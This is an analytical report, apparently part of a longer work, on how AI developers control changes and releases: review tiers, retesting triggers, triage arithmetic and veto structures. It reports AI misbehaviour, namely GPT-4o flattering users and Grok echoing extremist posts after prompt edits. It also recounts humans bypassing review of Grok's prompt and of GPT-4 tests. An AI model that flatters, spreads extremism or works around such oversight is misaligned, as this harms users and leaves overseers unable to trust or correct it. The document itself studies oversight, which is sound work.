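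A rule should allow the person on duty to make an urgent safety fix at once and require a review afterwards. For example, if a released model is giving dangerous advice and staff can restore its old system prompt, waiting will certainly cause harm, while restoring the prompt carries little risk. DORA recommends making the ordinary process fast enough to use in emergencies too, so that staff don't have to rely on an emergency process they rarely practise.

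The test's weakness is that an engineer who wants to ship a change today has an incentive to describe it as reversible and well understood. Companies can limit this bias by answering the test's questions in advance for whole classes of change. The engineer then only has to say which class a change belongs to, and a colleague can check the answer.

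## Sorting changes by risk and preventing unreviewed ones

A developer that answers those questions for whole classes of change has tiered review, in which the class of a change determines how much checking it gets. Companies that run large computer systems have worked this way for decades. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for managing IT services, sorts changes into standard, normal and emergency tiers.

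A standard change is a routine type of change that the company has approved in advance. Staff have made it many times and know how it can fail, so an engineer can follow the written steps without asking anyone. Replacing a broken server is a typical example. Reviewers examine a normal change before it takes effect. At an AI developer, normal changes would include new weights, a new tool or a redesigned safety filter. An emergency change takes effect at once, and reviewers examine it afterwards.

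The standard tier tends to grow because each addition to the list looks harmless by itself. A company can limit this growth by removing any type of change that causes an incident, and by making every entry expire after a year unless someone defends it.

The emergency tier attracts people who want to avoid the queue. One defence is to limit it to changes that reduce what a system can do, such as switching off a tool, tightening a filter or restoring an earlier prompt. Giving a model a new ability is rarely an emergency. Even a restriction can hurt people. For example, a hastily tightened filter might block users seeking help in a crisis, so the later review has to decide whether to keep the restriction. Reviewers are less likely to put off that review if unconfirmed changes lapse after three days.

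### When a change needs new safety tests

An AI developer's most expensive review is a full round of tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer cannot run these tests for every update, so its safety framework needs a rule for when a model has changed enough to be tested again.

The first frameworks set numerical triggers for new evaluations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, called for them whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for methods that get more out of the same hardware. Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, set the trigger at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind chose a sixfold increase in 2024. Both companies also tested every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and from better tools, which need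 little computing power. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of accumulated improvements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that period allowed the company to release a model if testing showed that it was well short of the capability thresholds, or if the stronger safeguards were already in place.

A numerical trigger, such as a fourfold increase in effective compute, also needs a baseline. Suppose each update raises effective compute by 30%. The sixth update would exceed the threshold if staff compared it with the last fully tested version, but no update would if they compared each version only with the one before.

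Compute has become a poorer guide as developers have found other ways to improve models, such as giving them new tools. OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, relies on judgement instead. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. A significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, can count. Because developers now update models so frequently, the 2025 version also introduced automated tests that staff can run more often, according to the technology site The Decoder.

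This wording covers more kinds of change than a compute figure, but the people who decide whether a change has a "plausible" chance of crossing a threshold may be the same people whose launch the tests would delay. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, criticised the new version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad overall about the update. His objection has some force, because fine-tuning a model on laboratory protocols may bring out an ability that tests of the original model missed.

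California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish information about a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one, but leaves the developer to explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial.

Anthropic has moved towards reporting on risk at regular intervals. Version 3.0 of its policy, announced in February (Anthropic, 2026), introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, also provides for outsiders to review them. Regular reports should pick up risks that build slowly across many small updates. But with a schedule alone, a dangerous change made the day after one report would not be covered until the next, months later.

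Each of these triggers misses something, so a developer should probably test whenever effective compute has grown by a set amount since the last tested version, a set period has passed since the last test, or the model has gained new access to tools or data. These triggers are all designed to detect new abilities, but a model can become worse behaved without becoming more capable, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did in April 2025 when an update made it flatter its users. Ordinary updates therefore also need some tests of behaviour.

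### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a formal version of the pre-approved tier. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a significant change to a device. For software that improves as it learns from more data, this could mean an application for every retraining. A December 2022 law lets manufacturers describe future changes in the original application. If the FDA authorises this predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

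FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the planned changes and how the changed device should perform. The second is a protocol for making and testing each change, including the standards it must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Plans are optional, and companies can still apply separately for each change.

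To use its plan, a manufacturer must first check that the change is on the list, and then that it followed the agreed methods and the device met the agreed standards. If so, it records the change and goes ahead. If not, the ordinary rules apply, as FDA staff explained in a January 2025 webinar, and the company will usually have to submit a new application. A retrained model that falls short of its performance standard loses the exemption, even though retraining was on the list.

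*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, so the model could not score well by recognising patients it had already seen. They also checked that the update was no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

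FDA keeps these plans narrow. In a 2024 draft quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, it asked for "only a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer could verify. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, FDA requires the comparison to use the version from before those changes, which guards against gradual drift. AI developers could apply the same rule when choosing their own baselines.

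Few manufacturers have taken up the offer. In *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Eglovitch (2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity but could not identify why companies held back. More recently, the consultancy Innolitics counted 12 records that mentioned plans among 86 authorisations (about 14%) in its *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), but a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

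One likely obstacle is that a plan can cover only what its writers foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate their changes when they apply. Under a similar arrangement in the European Union's AI Act, changes that a provider defined in advance don't need a new assessment. But the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

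General-purpose models make this harder. Fibresolve performs one task, and two numbers largely describe how well it does so. A chatbot has thousands of uses, and an update can improve most of them while damaging a few that nobody tested. FDA has met the same difficulty with generative AI for mental health. Guerrieri (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled (GenAI) Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, lists among the agency's open questions how specific a plan can be "given the nature of the technology".

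Change control plans therefore seem best suited to parts of an AI product that have a narrow function. A developer could let its misuse team retrain a classifier every week, as long as the new version blocks at least as many dangerous requests from a hidden test set and wrongly refuses no more harmless ones. It could hardly write such a plan for a new set of weights. A company that authorises its own plans also lacks the outside approval that gives the FDA's system much of its value, so the misuse team should not set the standards it has to meet.

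### The arithmetic of triage

When no plan covers a change, a person or program has to decide quickly whether it needs a full review. This step is called triage, and its error rates determine whether the rest of the system can cope.

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 changes a month, 20 of them risky, and its staff can fully review 80. One triage method catches 90% of the risky changes and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, while a stricter method catches 95% but wrongly flags 15%.

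| | First method | Stricter method |
|---|---|---|
| Risky changes sent to review | 18 | 19 |
| Harmless changes sent to review | 49 | 147 |
| Total sent to review | 67 | 166 |
| Risky changes missed | 2 | 1 |
| Reviews staff can do | 80 | 80 |
| Added to the queue each month | 0 | 86 |

Each month, the stricter method catches one more risky change and requires 99 more reviews. After six months the queue would hold 516 changes, more than half a year's work. To prevent that, staff will hurry or start approving whatever looks familiar. If a hurried review is even about 5% less likely to spot a problem than a careful one, the stricter method finds fewer risky changes than the first. The loss would probably be larger, because only one in nine changes sent to review is risky under the stricter method, compared with about one in four under the first, and people who rarely find anything tend to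 look less carefully.

Most of the workload comes from false alarms. With 80 reviews available, the first method could wrongly flag at most 6.3% of harmless changes before a queue formed. A safety team that wants to catch more should therefore first find out why harmless changes get flagged. If 30 of the 49 false alarms came from one badly worded question on a form, rewriting that question would free more than a third of the reviewers' capacity.

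The catch rate is also hard to measure. A company learns about false alarms quickly because reviewers see them, but the 2 missed changes are among the 933 that nobody examined. If staff used their 13 spare reviews each month to check a random sample of those, they would expect to find one missed change about every three years. They would learn more by adding known risky changes to the ones being triaged and counting how many are caught, although this tests only for kinds of risk they already know.

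### Faster writing, slower review

These figures assume a steady 1,000 changes a month, but AI coding tools can raise that number much faster than a company can hire reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a company's code, and merging it makes the change part of the product.

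The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among developers active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 requests a month to 44.3. Reviewers had to handle all of that increase, but AI tools account for only part of it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of coworkers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate was an increase of 46%. Two other methods gave much smaller effects, one of them not statistically significant.

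The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The typical request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. Humans reviewed 68% of requests, down from 89%, while automated reviewers examined 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers left written comments on 21% of requests, down from about 39%, and still approved about half without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

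People at the company were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the total had tripled, so the number that no human looked at grew roughly ninefold. The same growth would overwhelm the triage system above. If the number of changes rose 3.1 times and the share of risky ones stayed the same, the first method would send 208 changes a month to a staff who could now review 120.

The company saw no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the human review had been adding little, which would fit DORA's findings on outside approval. But these measures are rough, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they miss unnoticed defects, security incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company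 was also unusually well placed, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, so the researchers treat the gain in output as an upper bound.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. If a company does neither, some changes will still go unreviewed because its reviewers did not get to them. The choice matters more for an AI developer because some of its code controls sandboxes, monitoring and training. If a model writes a change to that code and a similar model reviews it, both may miss the same errors, and an error in monitoring code can hide later ones.

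### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta has applied automation to a broader kind of review. For years, staff assessed whether new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp risked violating privacy, harming children or spreading harmful content, and had to approve each feature before it reached users. Citing internal documents, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the broadcaster NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

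Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision identifies areas of risk and the requirements the project must meet. Before launch, the team verifies for itself that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, including those with new risks and those where the team asks for advice, but the team decides whether to involve human reviewers.

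Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". Its chief privacy officer for product, Michel Protti, told staff that the change would simplify decision-making. The company also said it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed, and that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, thought automation could reduce duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality needed it, provided that people checked it.

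The documents that NPR saw went further than Meta's description, showing that the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. A former executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would create higher risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, that most of their members are not privacy experts, and that self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

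The 90% figure attracted most of the attention but means little by itself, since the better method in the triage example sends 93% of changes through without a full review. Krieger's objection is more serious because it concerns who does the sorting. A team under pressure to launch answers the questionnaire, judges whether its project raises a new risk, and confirms that it has met the requirements. The questionnaire also covers only risks that somebody has already thought of, and a team may fail to recognise a new kind of risk even when it answers honestly. Meta could keep most of the speed and remove much of this weakness by having someone outside the product team decide which projects go to human review.

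In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, and Protti told staff that the move from manual to automated reviews had reduced the need for some roles, Business Insider reported. If the audits find serious misses, the company may have fewer experienced people to take the work back. Users in the European Union may see less change, because decisions about products and data there stay with Meta's Irish headquarters, according to an internal announcement. Publishing how many risky projects the audits find among the automated approvals would do much to settle the argument.

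### Three failures at xAI

A developer can sort changes by risk only if they are submitted for review. In 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had three public failures with its chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X. In each case, the model received an instruction it should never have been given.

In February, users who asked Grok about its instructions found that the system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, but did not say how long it had been active. He also said that xAI left its prompts visible so that people could see what it asked Grok to do. Users could catch the change because the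 prompt was visible, but only after it had gone live. By Babuschkin's account, one employee could change the instructions for every user without anyone else's approval.

The second failure came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*, an employee changed the prompt so that Grok would give a set answer on a political subject. Grok began telling users about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. The replies went on for hours before xAI reversed the change later that day. By then xAI had a review process for prompts, but it "was circumvented", according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company did not explain how. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized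 modification'* noted that it also did not say what had happened to those responsible.

Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the edit of 14 May was responsible. A company with a complete record of its model's instructions at each moment could investigate such a question in minutes.

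xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to make its code review stricter, and to monitor Grok around the clock, as Gonzales reported. It also promised checks to ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review. A technical block of this kind is worth more than another written rule, since the written rule had already failed.

The third failure had a different cause, an update xAI made on the night of 7 July to code that prepared material for Grok before the model saw it. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off Grok's public replies the following afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. In an apology on 12 July, the company explained that the new code had accidentally added a set of old instructions to the prompt. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending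 people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok echoed them. xAI said that it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and that it would publish the new prompt. It did not name an employee or describe the update as unauthorised.

The published prompts suggest another possible cause. A few days before the failure, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from well-supported politically incorrect claims. It deleted the line on 8 July. xAI's engineers tested the lines separately to see which ones produced the behaviour, and the company blamed the old instructions instead. Outsiders cannot repeat that test on the system as it was, so they have to take xAI's word for how much the newer line contributed.

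### Why one line can need a strict check

The length of a prompt edit is a poor guide to its risk. Engineers often judge code changes by length, which makes sense for most software because a longer change has more places for a mistake. But one new sentence in a prompt applies to every conversation as soon as it goes live, and the model may act on it in conversations its writer didn't anticipate. The May edit concerned a single political subject, yet it affected replies to people who had asked about other things.

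One person can edit a prompt alone, whereas training new weights takes many people, any of whom might notice a problem. A company that sorts changes by lines edited or hours of work will put prompt edits in its lightest tier. Sorting by how many users a change reaches and how predictable its effect is would put them much higher.

Stricter control need not be slow. The server that runs the model can block any prompt without a recorded approval from a second person. Before the prompt goes live, an automated test can run several hundred ordinary questions through the model and compare the answers with those produced under the old prompt. This test would probably have caught the May edit, since a question about sport should not produce an answer about South Africa. It would be less reliable at detecting subtle changes in tone, so a person should still read some of the answers.

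In the July failure, the harmful instructions came from code elsewhere in the system, so protecting the prompt file is not enough. A developer also needs to check the complete text that reaches the model, after every program has added its part. The developer can record that text and raise an alarm if any instruction in it does not match an approved version. Changes to the code that assembles the prompt belong in the same tier as changes to the prompt itself, even when the engineer making them considers them routine maintenance.

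The developer can also restrict its emergency procedure to prompts that reviewers have already approved, so that nobody can use it to add a new instruction.

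## Deciding who may approve, block or overrule

Requiring a second person to approve a prompt edit is a safeguard only if that person can refuse. The refusal must stand even if a colleague objects or, for a model release, if executives object, and they usually employ the person refusing. Developers have divided the power to approve, block or overrule in different ways, and most have published only part of their arrangements.

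Someone who recommends can warn the decision-maker, who is free to ignore the warning. Someone with a veto can block a decision but cannot make a different one. Someone who hears appeals can reopen a decision after it has been made.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group dates from the company's first framework. That framework also let the board of directors veto the leadership's decisions, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023).

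Under the April 2025 framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision about a release. That person also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. OpenAI notes that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". The group makes the final decision on some narrower questions, such as whether the framework covers an ambiguous case. The document doesn't name the members, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them report to the people launching the product. OpenAI says the short terms bring in fresh perspectives, but they also give members who want to stay a reason not to object too often.

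The Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, is above the advisory group. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left it in September 2024, when the company made it an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Executives would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The Decoder reported that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

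The committee's position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for commitments from OpenAI. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit that controls the corporation, and it can require safety measures, including halting a release. It is also supposed to have a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the terms of that right, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring.

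The committee has made some use of its power. In a November 2025 Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said it could "request delays of model releases", but would not say whether it had ever had to halt one. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions had held up other models. He said he had met no resistance. Both times Kolter spoke of requests, but the agreements allow the committee to *require* a halt. Outsiders cannot tell how much this difference matters until an executive refuses a request.

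The committee also has limited capacity. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. In its September 2026 review, it also noted that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter sat on the corporation's board. That month Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He adds expertise the committee needed, but he cannot do the work of a staff. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

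The committee also depends on executives to tell it what is happening. It is not publicly known whether anyone told it about the sandbox failures that preceded the Hugging Face breach. The advisory group has a similar problem. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its decisions at each stage of a model's development "may be reviewed" with the group, which leaves executives or their staff to decide which cases the group sees.

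OpenAI's written rules are also out of date. The April 2025 framework predates the restructuring and doesn't mention the committee's power to require a halt. OpenAI's separate governance framework, which the company can be penalized for breaking, refers to the April 2025 framework's outdated appendix for who approves a deployment. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the April 2025 framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

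### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic makes one named person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, accountable for its safety framework. Under the policy the company adopted in October 2024, the officer approved training and release decisions, interpreted the policy in unclear cases, and reported serious breaches to the board. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post that month.

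Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote a report on any model that might have reached a capability threshold and gathered comments from inside and outside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided together whether to go ahead. If they did, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board before the release. The policy did not specify what would happen if the two disagreed. Anthropic rewrote much of the policy in February 2026, so current practice may differ from this original design.

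Kaplan's seniority makes him hard to ignore, and he understands the models. But he also helps lead the research that produces them, so he has a stake in the work he reviews. An officer from outside research would be more independent but would probably know less about what was going on.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and they can elect a share of its directors that grows over time to a majority. Under the 2024 policy, they received the same release documents as the board, and Anthropic had to consult them before changing the policy, but they could not veto a release. If they disliked one, their main recourse was to choose different directors later, which might change the company's direction but would come too late to stop that release. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees'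 consent.

### Five companies compared

Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* lists three internal councils that might approve the response plan for a model approaching a dangerous capability, but does not specify which of them must agree. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, gives the decision to an unnamed leadership team that can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from that month, gives the decision to the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates.

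The table shows what each company has published about its arrangements. The dates matter because companies revise these documents often.

| Company and basis | Recommends | Decides | Can veto | Hears an appeal | What the board sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework and agreements) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board; Safety and Security Committee | No set route, but the committee can review decisions | Briefings on major releases; reports on request |
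| Anthropic (October 2024 policy) | Staff who write the reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The decision and evidence, before release |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Undisclosed | One or more internal councils | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Meta (February 2025) | Project teams and other reviewers | Unnamed leadership team | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
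| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executives for AI governance, or delegates | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | General oversight; details undisclosed |

These gaps are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that the frameworks generally left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for governance was 20%, although a company that copied the best published practice on every point would have scored 75%. Anthropic scored 75% on whether it had a dedicated executive risk officer, Microsoft scored 25%, and the median score was zero. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company with good unwritten arrangements would still score badly. But written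 arrangements matter because a safety reviewer needs to be able to cite them in a dispute with an executive.

### Where safety staff work

A safety researcher inside a product team hears about a risky feature early in its design, when it is still easy to change. But the researcher's manager wants the feature to launch, and may decide the researcher's pay. Staff in a separate safety department have less to fear from that manager, but they tend to hear about the feature later, and product teams may treat them as an obstacle.

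OpenAI moved towards embedding in July 2026, when it split up its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* observed that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. That could matter if a model's hacking ability made a biological risk worse, for example by helping someone break into a laboratory's systems. The split did not stop OpenAI from acting on cyber risk, which led it to slow work on its next model a few weeks later. It has not disclosed who made that decision.

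A company can get much of the benefit of both arrangements by separating where people work from whom they report to. Safety staff can sit with a product team every day while the head of safety decides their pay and promotions. They will still come to like their colleagues and want the launch to succeed, so someone who has not worked on the product should make the final recommendation.

### One person or a committee

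When one person approves a release, they can act quickly, and everyone knows whom to ask about it afterwards. But that person may be ill, overloaded or wrong, and an executive has to persuade only them. A committee brings in more kinds of expertise, though each member can assume that someone else has read the difficult parts of the documentation.

Much depends on how many committee members it takes to block a release. Suppose a committee has five members who judge independently. Each has a 60% chance of noticing a serious flaw and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe model.

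| Rule for blocking | Flawed models blocked | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One member alone decides | 60% | 10% |
| Three of the five must object | 68% | 1% |
| Any one of the five can object | 99% | 41% |

Majority voting catches only slightly more flawed models than a single reviewer, but it nearly eliminates false alarms. Letting any panel member block a release catches almost every flawed model but also stops two in five safe ones. A developer might accept that many false alarms to avoid irreversible harm if an objection meant a week of extra tests, but not if it meant cancelling the model.

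Real members don't judge independently, because they read the same report and hear the same presentation. A fact missing from both will mislead all five. Writing down their views before discussing the case helps keep their judgements separate. At OpenAI, the chair of the advisory group makes the group's final decisions, so formally the members advise the chair, who advises the chief executive.

A company can combine the two arrangements by having a committee give written opinions and one executive sign the decision. The executive then cannot shift responsibility to the committee, and the committee's doubts stay on record.

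### Advice, veto and silence

One can reasonably argue that safety staff should only advise. The chief executive then remains responsible for the outcome and cannot blame a safety department for approving a bad model. Advisers may also speak more freely when their objection alone would not stop a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone with a veto may save it for extreme cases and let smaller problems pass.

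Advice works poorly when the decision-maker is under strong pressure to launch, so in those cases someone who does not gain from the launch should hold a veto. The company should also state in advance who can override the veto, so that people don't have to work it out during a dispute.

Companies also need to decide what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond. A release that requires the reviewer's consent waits for a response, while one that only an objection can stop goes ahead. Suppose a reviewer gets through 45 of the 50 requests that arrive in a month. The other five projects wait under a consent rule, but under an objection rule they go ahead unexamined, and they look the same in the records as projects the reviewer read and had no objection to.

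OpenAI's ban on filibusters means that silence from its advisory group cannot stop a release. This prevents the group from delaying a release indefinitely, which could be dangerous if the release fixed a safety fault. A narrower rule would also prevent this by requiring the group's consent for new abilities and wider access, setting a deadline for its answer, and sending the case to the board's committee if the deadline passed. Rules that let a change proceed unless the group objects suit changes that staff can easily reverse. Power to halt a training run raises further problems, because the harm may come within minutes.

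### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk among three lines of defence, a model the Institute of Internal Auditors set out in a 2013 position paper. The staff who do the work form the first line and manage the risks they create. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, which sets standards and challenges the first. Internal auditors form the third line, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

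Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) applies the three-lines model to AI developers and argues that it could help them find gaps in their risk management. Research and product teams would be the first line, and a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would fit in the second. Many developers seem to have little of the third line, internal audit. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on it. Outside evaluators can do part of this work, but a company may limit what they see.

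The main objection to the three-lines model is that it spreads responsibility thinly. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards made this criticism in 2013, after the financial crisis and a series of bank scandals. It concluded that the model had given banks a false sense of security, that responsibilities had become blurred, and that risk and audit staff had lacked the standing to challenge the people making money. Traders could assume that the risk department would catch mistakes, while the risk department relied on information from the traders.

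Extra checks can make things worse if each line relaxes because the others exist. If three independent lines each miss 10% of serious faults, only 0.1% of those faults get past all three. But if each line relaxes and misses half, 12.5% get through, more than the 10% that one careful check would miss. If the second and third lines only read the first line's report, they may catch almost nothing that the first line missed.

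The Institute revised the model in 2020 to put more weight on cooperation between the lines. The commission's criticism applies most strongly where three groups share one vague duty, such as "ensuring safety". An AI developer can reduce the problem by giving each line a different task. The product team shows that its safeguards work, the safety department tries to break them, and the auditors check whether the release matched what was approved. A single executive should still answer for the result.

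### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. Two episodes from around the end of 2022 show how people can bypass such a board, although only one is well established.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* he had heard that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. The company later confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Kokotajlo also said, citing secondhand accounts, that the board did nothing to prevent a wider rollout once it found out.

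In the other episode, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contested GPT-4 features, according to Keach Hagey's biography of him, *The Optimist* (2025). Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one of them. Hagey also reports that the directors learned about the India test from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

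These accounts rely heavily on people who opposed Altman. Toner and three other directors removed him in November 2023, and he returned within days. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, an article in *The Atlantic* based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees reported that the directors had found Altman less than forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the safety board's protocols. This partly supports Hagey's account, though both writers may have spoken to the same people. A law firm's review for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. The published summary did not say which features the board had approved.

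A shared register of approvals would have quickly settled the dispute over the features. It would need to list each feature separately, because people can disagree about what an approval of "GPT-4" covers. The India test needed a stronger remedy, because Microsoft could run the model whether or not the board had met. The board's authority therefore depended on somebody remembering to ask. A technical block like the one for unapproved prompts would have removed that weakness. The companies also needed a rule that anyone who discovered a missing approval must tell both companies' directors.

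### Signs of an empty veto

A veto that has never been used, like that of the British advisory boards that rejected no changes, may be worthless or may have made teams more careful. It is hard to tell which after only a few releases. If a competent reviewer would block one major release in ten, there is still a 43% chance of no refusals in eight releases. After 30 releases the chance falls to about 4%, and a record of no refusals starts to look suspicious. A company that makes four major releases a year would need more than seven years to reach 30, so in the meantime it needs other evidence, such as how often a reviewer delayed a launch, narrowed a model's access or demanded another safeguard. The two delays Kolter described are evidence of this kind, though outsiders would learn more if they knew what changed as a result.

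Launch dates can show earlier whether reviewers are able to block a release. If a company announces a launch for the 20th and sends reviewers the test results on the 17th, the reviewers must either approve it or embarrass the company publicly. Staff can compare the date when reviewers received the full evidence with the date when the company first promised the product to a customer or booked an event. If the company usually commits first, reviewers can influence the details of a launch but will seldom stop it. The company can prevent this by keeping the date provisional until reviewers have answered.

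Overruling is harder to detect when a reviewer who expects to lose softens a recommendation before anyone writes it down. OpenAI's framework provides for a record of the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary of its recommendations. The company also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead with major releases. But the framework does not specifically require the chief executive to record why they rejected the group's advice. A useful record would include the reviewers' first draft, the final recommendation, the decision, and a signed reason for any difference between them. It should go to the board's committee automatically, so that a reviewer whom the chief executive has overruled does not have to decide whether to report it.

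## Setting the tests and the time they get

Reviewers who can refuse a release still need evidence to act on. The amount of evidence depends on which tests staff ran and how long they had to run them. A developer can require a minimum testing period, such as 20 days before any release. It can instead require a list of tests and allow the release once staff have finished them, or keep testing until a named person is satisfied.

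### Periods, lists and judgement

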